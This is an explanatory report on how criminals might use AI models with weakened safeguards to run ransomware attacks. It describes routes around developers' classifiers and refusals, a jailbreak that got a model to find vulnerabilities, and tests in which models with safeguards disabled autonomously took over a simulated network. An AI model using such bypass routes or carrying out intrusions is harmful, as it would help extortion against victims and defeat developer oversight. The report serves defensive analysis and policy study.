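# Criminal use of unrestricted AI models to find vulnerabilities and deploy ransomware

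## How ransomware crime works and what a safety classifier does

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's data so the attacker can demand payment to restore it. It became a workable business in 2013, when one gang combined strong encryption with payment in cryptocurrency, according to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency (NCA). Victims since then include Ireland's health service, an American fuel pipeline and British local councils.

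Criminals have begun to use AI models in such attacks. Current large language models can write software and operate computers. A model run as an agent works in a loop, using software tools, reading the results and choosing the next step, and it can carry on a long task with little supervision. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a post on the safeguards blog of the AI company Anthropic, reports that criminal groups now run AI-driven campaigns similar to one by suspected state-sponsored attackers that Anthropic had reported in late 2025.

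The leading developers train their models to refuse to help with ransomware attacks and run further checks around them. An unrestricted model has no working refusals or checks, because its developer built it that way, somebody altered it, or a tester switched them off. A criminal who gets hold of a capable unrestricted model could direct it to carry out an attack.

### From break-in to ransom

*What is Cyber Extortion?*, by the security company SentinelOne, describes the usual order of events. Attackers get into a network, gain wider privileges, move from machine to machine, copy data out, and only then encrypt the victim's files. American investigators have found that attackers spend days or weeks exploring the network before the encryption starts. Many victims notice nothing until then.

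Ransomware criminals usually break in wherever they can, then choose among the victims. They scan the internet for business equipment with a known flaw that the owner has not fixed, try common passwords, or buy stolen logins, which typically cost under $100. The NCSC and NCA attribute most incidents to poor basic security, and judge that installing fixes, managing passwords properly and requiring a second proof of identity at login would interrupt most attacks. Once inside, intruders often spread using the same remote-management and security-testing tools that legitimate administrators use, so nobody can simply ban the tools.

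Stealing data now matters as much to ransomware criminals as encrypting it. Data extortion means demanding payment for not publishing stolen data, with or without encryption. Europol, the EU police agency, reports in its yearly assessment of online crime, *IOCTA 2026* (2026), that many victims now pay more readily to prevent a leak than to recover their files, because businesses have become better at coping with lost data. Attackers adjust to the victim. They may encrypt a logistics company's systems because it cannot work without them, but threaten to publish a clinic's records without encrypting anything. If the victim pays, the criminals split the cryptocurrency into small sums, pass it through several exchanges and convert it into ordinary money. Most victims never pay, so the criminals have to attack many of them.

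### Who does what

Few criminals do all of this themselves. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describes in *Organised Cybercrime* how ransomware developers recruit affiliates, who carry out the attacks for a share of the payments, while other specialists sell access to victims' networks or launder the proceeds. The affiliate obtains access to the victim's network and carries out the intrusion. The developer typically provides a web portal for generating a fresh copy of the ransomware, a channel for negotiating with the victim, and a site for publishing stolen data.

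Access brokers work at an early stage of a ransomware attack. They buy stolen logins in bulk or scan for vulnerable systems, test which ones let them in, estimate the size of the network behind each one, and look up the company's value in business databases. Then they sell access to the promising ones for thousands of dollars.

The split of the ransom suggests that the software is cheap and that suppliers compete for the scarce people who can carry out an intrusion. NCSC and NCA put the supplier's share at about 45% until shortly before 2023, and said competition was pushing it down. According to Europol, affiliates of Qilin, a leading supplier, were keeping 80% to 85% by 2025, in a market with more than 120 active ransomware brands. Closed groups such as Cl0p, whose members have probably worked together for years, are exceptions. They write their own malware and run their own attacks, and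 they leave fewer traces in the criminal marketplaces that police seize.

A model that could do several of these jobs would let one person keep the shares that now go to others. It would also leave investigators with fewer accomplices to find.

### Four tasks and what they have required

A model could plausibly help an attacker find vulnerabilities (flaws that let an intruder in or give them wider control), avoid detection, identify valuable data, and deploy the ransomware. These tasks have required very different things of the people doing them.

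Finding zero-days, which are flaws that a software maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed, has required the scarcest skill, and developing attacks on them is expensive. Most ransomware criminals instead buy attack code for published flaws or adapt public examples. NCSC and NCA found that in most cases such code was circulating on criminal forums less than a week after the maker released a fix. These attacks still work because some owners are slow to install fixes. In 2023, about a tenth of the servers in one count of a common business email system remained open to attack months after the fix came out. Cl0p is the best-known group to have used zero-days repeatedly, and its victim count jumped when it did.

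Avoiding detection also takes skill, but criminals can hire specialists who alter malware until antivirus products no longer detect it. Larger organisations also use endpoint detection software, which monitors individual computers for signs of attack, so intruders have to avoid notice the whole time they are in the network.

Identifying valuable data mostly takes time, because someone has to go through a company's files, often in a foreign language, and work out which ones would hurt the company. *LLMs & Ransomware* (2025), by SentinelOne's research arm SentinelLABS, gives the example of a Russian-speaking criminal who may pass over a file called "Rechnung", the German for invoice, which a language model would not. In August 2025 the ransomware group DragonForce began offering to analyse stolen data for its affiliates and use it to draft call scripts and letters, for a fee that Europol says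 can exceed 20% of the ransom.

Writing ransomware is not technically challenging, according to the NCSC and NCA, and criminals can also get existing code. One seller offered the complete source code of a working strain for $2,000, and the code of other strains has leaked for free. The hard part is gaining enough control of the network beforehand to encrypt the systems that the business depends on.

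### The layers around a hosted model

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and customers reach it over the internet. The developer can therefore add several layers of protection against criminal use. Anthropic calls the combination "defense in depth" in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and concedes that no single layer is perfect.

In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. Users can sometimes get around this with a jailbreak, an unusual way of prompting that gets a model to do what it would otherwise decline. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests using prompts the company chose, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

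A safety classifier is a separate AI system that reads a model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, whether or not the main model would refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a version that works in two steps. A probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines the flagged conversations, and its output is combined with the probe's to determine whether to block. On most of Anthropic's services, an older and less capable model answers the blocked request instead. Ransomware is among the uses these classifiers are meant to stop.

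Access controls determine who may use which version. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. OpenAI likewise opened Astra's most advanced security abilities to a small group of testers at first. It also has the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

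The developer also searches past conversations for patterns of abuse that the other layers missed, and can close accounts. This requires it to keep records. *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic retains business customers' data for 30 days when they use models of this class. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 assess each of its own conversations just after responding. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the model flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Those percentages measure agreement with another AI system, so they don't account for misuse that both missed. But the method also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, which is better evidence that review helps.

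### What goes when the safeguards go

If only the classifier is removed, the model still tends to refuse malicious requests. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1, working as a coding agent without the extra production safeguards, 61 malicious requests ten times each. It refused 90.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, refused 83.6%. These averages do not show whether the same few requests succeeded at every attempt or whether repeated attempts would eventually work for any of them, and a criminal can always ask again. The account checks and the later review also remain, so a user who gets an answer may still lose the account.

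Anthropic's training process also produces what it calls a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, including refusals. "Safeguards off" can therefore describe a model that declines most criminal requests or one that declines none, and a test result is hard to interpret without knowing which. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where it tests refusals with the production classifiers off and notes that this measures only one layer of safeguards.

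With every layer gone, the model attempts whatever the user asks, no filter stops the answer, nobody has checked who the user is, and the developer receives no record. The remaining limits are the model's ability, the criminal's competence and the victim's defences. SentinelLABS points out that researchers learn how criminals use AI mainly from reports by the companies that provide the models, and more rarely from victims who find traces. Those companies have nothing to report when a criminal runs a model privately, so the public learns less about such crimes as well.

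### Routes to a less restricted model

There are several ways to end up with fewer safeguards, and they do not remove the same ones.

| Route | Refusal training | Classifier | Access controls | Developer's later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | As the developer left it | None by default | None | None |
| Altered copy | Weak or absent | None by default | None | None |
| Service sold to criminals | Depends on the model behind it | Depends on the model behind it | The seller's own, if any | Only if a mainstream provider hosts the model |
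| Resold access | Intact | As on the original account | Fail: the user is not the account holder | Intact, but leads to the wrong customer |
| Stolen weights | Intact until the thief alters them | None by default | None | None |
| False account of one's purpose | Intact, but open to persuasion | Looser if the developer grants special access | Fail if the developer believes the story | Intact |

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor its use. Further training can then weaken or remove the model's refusals. SentinelLABS saw a clear rise in criminal interest in open models and expected the more capable ransomware crews to end up running their own models. Some sellers instead offer criminals a ready-made service, so buyers don't have to run a model themselves.

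Theft of a developer's weights (the model's parameters) would be more serious, because the thief could obtain a stronger model than any the public can download. OpenAI encrypts its stored copies of Astra and restricts access to them, which makes theft harder.

Lying about one's purpose sometimes works because much security work is dual use, meaning useful to both attackers and defenders. A company may hire a tester to break into its own network, and the tester's requests can look just like an attacker's. In a July 2026 post on its safeguards, Anthropic says the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and a model usually cannot verify either from a conversation. Anthropic's own audit found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

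### Uplift

Uplift is what a person can do with a model beyond what they could do with the tools they already had. The same pocket calculator is a great help to someone who would otherwise divide large numbers on paper, and almost no help to someone with a phone.

Anthropic applies this reasoning to a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could have found the flaw that month, assuming no other tool could, would have helped an attacker a great deal, but one that finds it today adds nothing because every scanner already detects it. A model also provides less uplift if most of its suggestions are wrong and only an expert can pick out the good ones, since the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

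Researchers at Amazon got Claude Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and all of them could write the demonstration code. It concluded that the bypass had exposed no unique capability, and the government lifted the controls on June 30, 2026.

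Comparing a new model with available tools is right in principle, because help that criminals could get elsewhere changes little. But each new model raises the baseline for the next, so every release can look like a small step while the total help available to criminals keeps growing. The baseline should also include only what criminals can use, and several of the weaker models in Anthropic's comparison were hosted models with their own safeguards.

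Criminals can already buy ransomware tools on a criminal market. A model that only writes encryption software gives them code they can already get cheaply or for free. A model that reliably finds unknown flaws would give most affiliates something they have rarely been able to afford, and one that reads a stolen archive overnight would save even an expert crew days of work.

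## What one developer's classifiers are meant to block

In July 2026 Anthropic published a detailed list of the cybersecurity requests it wants its classifiers to block. The list covers Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model that approved organisations use as Mythos 5. Anthropic had full access to the model without its safeguards, so what it chose to block is evidence of what it thought the model could do for a criminal.

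When Anthropic launched the two models in June, it said that models of this class "pose a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors" and that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. These statements prove little by themselves, because a company has a commercial reason to call its product powerful. Anthropic's actions are more persuasive. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams, and it released Fable knowing that those safeguards would frustrate paying customers.

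### Four categories of request

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, according to how dangerous they are likely to be.

Prohibited uses are those that help attackers far more than defenders, are openly criminal, or could do very great harm. They include ransomware and other malware, attacks that wipe data, digital sabotage of power or water supplies, evading security software, and copying stolen data out of a victim's network. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly do some of these things, for instance to test whether their own alarms work, but it wants the classifiers to block all of them.

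High-risk dual use covers what professional testers do in an authorised break-in: getting in through a flaw or a stolen password, gaining wider privileges, moving between machines, and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Anthropic planned to block this work too until it could better restrict it to trusted users. In October 2026 it expanded its vetted access scheme for security professionals.

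Low-risk dual-use requests lean towards defence. They cover scanning systems that anyone can reach over the internet and finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.

Benign use includes writing secure code, installing fixes, reading logs, taking captured malware apart to see how it works, and responding to an attack. If a classifier blocks one of these requests, Anthropic counts that as a mistake.

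The tasks of a ransomware attack fall into different categories:

| Part of the attack | Closest items on Anthropic's list | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities | Flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | High-risk dual use |
| Finding vulnerabilities | Flaws that other models or tools can find; scanning public systems | Low-risk dual use |
| Gaining control of the network | Exploits, password attacks, wider privileges, movement between machines | High-risk dual use |
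| Avoiding detection | Evading antivirus and endpoint detection, tampering with logs | Prohibited |
| Identifying valuable data | No item for reading or ranking files; copying stolen data out is listed | Prohibited for the copying only |
| Deploying ransomware | Writing or improving ransomware, encrypting data for extortion | Prohibited |

The ban on ransomware is the clearest entry, but it probably hinders criminals the least, since they can buy working code or get it free. Affiliates more often lack the skill to take control of a network. Help with that is in the high-risk category, where every block also affects honest testers.

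Sorting stolen files is the task the classifiers cover least. A request to pick out the most sensitive contracts in a folder looks like ordinary office work and need not mention hacking. Anthropic also excludes fraud, scams and general financial crime from the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers, though it says separate classifiers block some of the activities it excludes. If an agent broke into the network itself, the classifiers would have checked its activity long before it reached the files. But a criminal who stole the files by other means could use the model only for sorting. Stopping that would depend mostly on the model's own refusals and on Anthropic's later review of conversations.

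### The safety margin

Classifiers make mistakes, and users can sometimes trick them. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless, and calls these requests the safety margin. With a wider margin, a request has to look more clearly safe before the model will answer it. This makes a disguised criminal request less likely to get through, but it also blocks more legitimate requests that resemble dangerous ones.

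Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people ask a model about software flaws and ten of them are criminals. With a narrow margin, the classifier stops seven criminals and 200 honest users. With a wide margin, it stops nine criminals and 1,500 honest users. Widening the margin therefore stops two more criminals but also blocks 1,300 more honest users. Honest users greatly outnumber criminals in this example, so even a small rise in the error rate affects many of them.

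Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider safety margin than any of its earlier models. After the Amazon researchers' report, it trained an additional classifier, which it said would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a July 2026 article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes running into the safeguards while using Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks.

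The margin also protects against some jailbreaks. If the classifier normally blocks much harmless work, a user who gets slightly past it may obtain nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets a user into the margin, narrow and harmful if it unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. In Anthropic's view, every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June was minor.

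A classifier with a wider safety margin still can't separate defenders from attackers who make the same request. During the dispute over Fable 5, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted an argument that defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and that a developer cannot remove this ability from a model without making it worse at fixing bugs. If that is right, Anthropic must either block defenders or accept that some attackers will get the same help, unless it can find out who is asking.

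Blocking a request does less harm to honest users when an older model answers it instead, because they often still get some answer. Criminals may get one too. For Fable 5, the older model was Claude Opus 4.8. It lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But Opus 4.8 was one of the weaker models that could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. For requests like those, the classifier mostly takes away the newer model's advantage.

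### Which vulnerabilities the model may look for

Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from "high-uplift vulnerability finding", its term for finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. These include very complex flaws that usually only top security experts would spot. If many other models can find a flaw, Anthropic argues, it's better to let Fable find it and help fix it.

This follows from the idea of uplift. If a flaw is easy to find, a criminal can turn to another model, so a refusal mostly hinders programmers who were already using Fable and wanted to fix the flaw. If only Fable can find the flaw, the criminal has no substitute, so a refusal does more good.

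Anthropic also relies on an older argument from the security profession, that finding flaws and responsibly disclosing them helps defenders more than attackers. A program's maker can fix a reported flaw for all its users at once. Anthropic points out that the US government has long favoured disclosure in the vast majority of cases.

The argument is weaker for ransomware than for software security in general, because ransomware criminals often attack through flaws that already have a fix. Anthropic accepts that attackers can work out an exploit from a public report or from the fix, so it blocks the automatic writing of exploits even where it would allow a search for flaws. The argument also depends on whoever finds a flaw reporting it, which a criminal would not do.

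A small company's custom software may contain flaws that any recent model would find, and if the company has never checked for them, the first person to use a model to look could be an intruder. Blocking Fable alone would not prevent this while other models remain available, but the fact that other models can find a flaw is a poor guide to whether a particular company is safe from it.

The rule is also difficult to apply. Nobody can be sure how hard a flaw is to find until somebody has found it, but a classifier has to act on the request or on the answer as it is being generated. The safety margin covers some of this uncertainty but also blocks many searches that Anthropic would prefer to allow. By October 2026, the company was describing its publicly available models as having conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work" (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). An ordinary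 user therefore gets much less help than the high-uplift rule alone would suggest.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Export controls imposed on June 12, 2026, after the Amazon report, barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored public access to Fable on July 1, after it had trained the new classifier and the controls had ended.

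People who knew the case disagreed about how serious the bypass was, and they had no agreed measure of severity to appeal to. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read the Amazon report, told Axios in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, puts more weight on Anthropic's conduct, saying that the Commerce Department acted when the company did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

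Anthropic has since proposed one, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 goes to expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if somebody misuses it.
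- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack that the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models a person needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential scores zero.

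If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however public or easy to use it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples of the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a common database attack, taken from ordinary tutorials, rates CJS-0.

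Assessors may raise the level if they think the total score understates the danger, but they may not lower it. For example, a secret, laborious technique that yields one devastating flaw could have a modest total, because it would score nothing for breadth and little for ease or discoverability. Anthropic says an assessor might raise the level for a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, for a jailbreak that the developer cannot fix soon, or for one that becomes much worse in combination with others. The ban on lowering the level matters because the assessor may work for the company whose model has failed, and would then have a reason to play the problem down, though such an assessor could still choose low scores to begin with.

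Anthropic illustrates the scoring with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, the capability gain would have been high and the assessor would have gone on to score the other axes. If one finds it today, the capability gain is zero because the attacker's other options have improved, so the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

That is a sensible result for the discovery of a flaw, but old flaws still matter because ransomware criminals earn much of their income from them. A model that checked thousands of companies for old flaws and then broke into the vulnerable ones would discover nothing new, yet it could save an affiliate weeks of work. Anthropic's definition allows for this, because a jailbreak that greatly speeds up experts can receive the highest score. In the Log4Shell example, the only consideration is whether the attacker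 could have found the flaw some other way. The rating of a ransomware case would therefore depend heavily on how an assessor weighs saved labour.

Resilient Cyber compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS gave the industry a common language, but organisations also used it to decide what to fix first. This worked badly because a base score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or what the affected machine does. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS. Jailbreak scores could mislead in the same way, because none of the four axes measures where the model is used. The same technique is far more dangerous in an agent that can operate a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

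The newsletter also doubts that outsiders will trust a scale maintained by the companies whose models it rates, and would prefer an independent standards group to take it over. The worry has some basis. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, by Adam Gleave and colleagues, reports that developers listen to researchers who bring them jailbreaks but dispute how severe the findings are and set their own timetable for fixing them. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these developers. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system uses similar criteria: capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A shared system may spare the industry a separate scale for every company, but the developers would still be rating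 themselves.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version of OpenAI's Astra model will review code for security problems and help fix them, but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is usable. Anthropic puts exploit development in its high-risk category, so a criminal would meet a refusal at about the same point with either company.

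OpenAI accepts a similar trade-off. It rates Astra's cybersecurity risk "critical", a level none of its earlier models had reached, and warns that its safeguards may flag legitimate activity as misuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that such errors could interrupt long-running agent tasks and even work unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may get a chance to review the flagged action, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

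Google DeepMind's public position is less specific than Anthropic's about individual requests. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the independent AI evaluator METR includes it among twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. Such policies set capability thresholds, which require a developer to add safeguards if a model becomes able to do a certain kind of serious harm. Anthropic's list, by contrast, shows users which requests are likely to run into trouble. In its products, Google appears to have made much the same choice as its competitors. According to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the analyst firm Futurum Group, Google, like Anthropic, puts its most cyber-capable configurations behind separate access tiers.

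### Intentions and results

All these documents describe what a developer wants its safeguards to do. Anthropic calls its list the "current intended behavior" of the classifiers and says it may change. It reports that its new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but this figure covers only that technique, which Anthropic had trained the classifier to recognise. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

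Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber reports a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The practical issue for a criminal is how much time, skill and money it takes to find a prompt that works, which the proof doesn't establish.

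For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the outside tester FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models, all tested under identical conditions. The safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but FAR.AI bypassed those on a Google model and an xAI model for less than $300 each. All four companies had published frontier safety policies.

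## Tests of models with their safeguards switched off

Anthropic's list of blocked requests is only indirect evidence of what its models could do for a criminal. Testers can measure that ability directly by switching off a model's safeguards and giving it a network to attack. With the safeguards on, a failed attack might only mean that the model had refused.

The hardest published test of this kind comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models before and after release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a well-secured simulated company network without human help.

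### The Zero Energy network

AISI calls its simulated networks cyber ranges. A model has to plan its own attack on the range, carry out a long chain of steps and recover when one fails. The hardest range so far, Zero Energy, imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the NCSC reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the work took five months.

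AISI deliberately left a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy, so a model had to discover an unplanned way through. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate parts for corporate work, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them, and endpoint protection software runs automatically.

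Each model started with a network connection but no login. AISI told it to gain administrator control of the Windows computers in the research part of the network and gave it no other guidance. An affiliate has to do something similar before deploying ransomware. The test went no further, so the models did not have to pick out valuable files, copy data out or encrypt anything.

### Twenty-three successes and a model that never succeeded

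GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every time. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompting.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. News reports focused on the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some compared that time with the five months spent building the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that building a test is a different task from passing it, and that the comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed.

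Twelve successes in a row against one network are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on that network. A model that failed one run in five would succeed twelve times in a row only about 7% of the time. But single runs against twelve differently built networks would have been better evidence of how many real companies are at risk.

How the models succeeded surprised AISI as much as their score did. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened systems, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. The behaviour makes it harder to explain the result as a replay of well-known attacks. It also goes beyond what most affiliates do, since they rely on other people's attack code.

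### How the test differed from a real attack

The network's endpoint protection ran automatically, but no security team, human or AI, watched for alerts or responded to them. A real team would have had more than 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. AISI therefore says that the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm on a live network. Avoiding detection is one of the main tasks in a ransomware attack, though it matters less against small companies that have no one watching for alerts.

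A mistake in the network's configuration also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the internet-facing machines. They still had no login, but AISI says they effectively began from "assumed compromise", as if an intruder already had a foothold. The test is therefore weak evidence that the models could break into a company from the internet, but better evidence of what they could do once inside, which is where a criminal who buys access from a broker begins. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

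Some smaller details probably helped the models too. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they did not work well on its virtual machines. The computers also lacked software fixes issued from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. It also had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old systems, so an intruder had fewer ways in but also less to search.

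The models were also held back by having no internet access, so they could not look anything up or download a tool during the attack. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and expects that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a person steering it could improve them. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which would be closer to how most criminals would use them, since a criminal could step in whenever the model got stuck.

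*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report on the test, says that AISI disabled the models' "cyber safeguards", which could mean the classifiers alone. Thesis9 takes the phrase to cover both the safety training and the filters. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards for high-risk security work and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. The published results include no matching runs with safeguards on, so they cannot show how much the safeguards protect.

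### From April to December 2026

AISI has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes where they stood in the spring of 2026. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. AISI's simpler tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed 73% of them.

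Each of those challenges tests one skill at a time. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network, to test a whole attack. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part rather than the control system.

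AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model could also attack well-defended networks, because the test ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete The Last Ones, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. The best model could now do everything in AISI's existing ranges at least sometimes. AISI then built harder ranges, ending with Zero Energy.

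| Results published | Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
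| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In about seven months, the best result went from occasional success on a weak network with a planted route to success in every run on a hardened network with no planted route. AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot say by how much. A larger budget of tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) probably does not explain the improvement. In April, Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the harder network used 73.1 million.

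The table makes progress look more sudden than it was, because a model gets credit only for finishing the whole attack. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model has to get all of them right. If its success rate at each step rises from 60% to 95%, the share of attacks it finishes rises from less than one in a hundred to about six in ten.

Tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates the security risks of AI models, suggest that something like this happened between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "elite" class. The older model already had some of this ability, though its complete failure on Zero Energy would suggest otherwise.

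AISI says it has revised its forecasts upwards several times this year and sees no sign that progress is slowing. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. If so, any developer that builds a better coding agent is likely to build a better attacker too, and will have to rely on safeguards to prevent attacks while still allowing ordinary coding.

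### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

"Critical" is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-days of every level of severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working exploits without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

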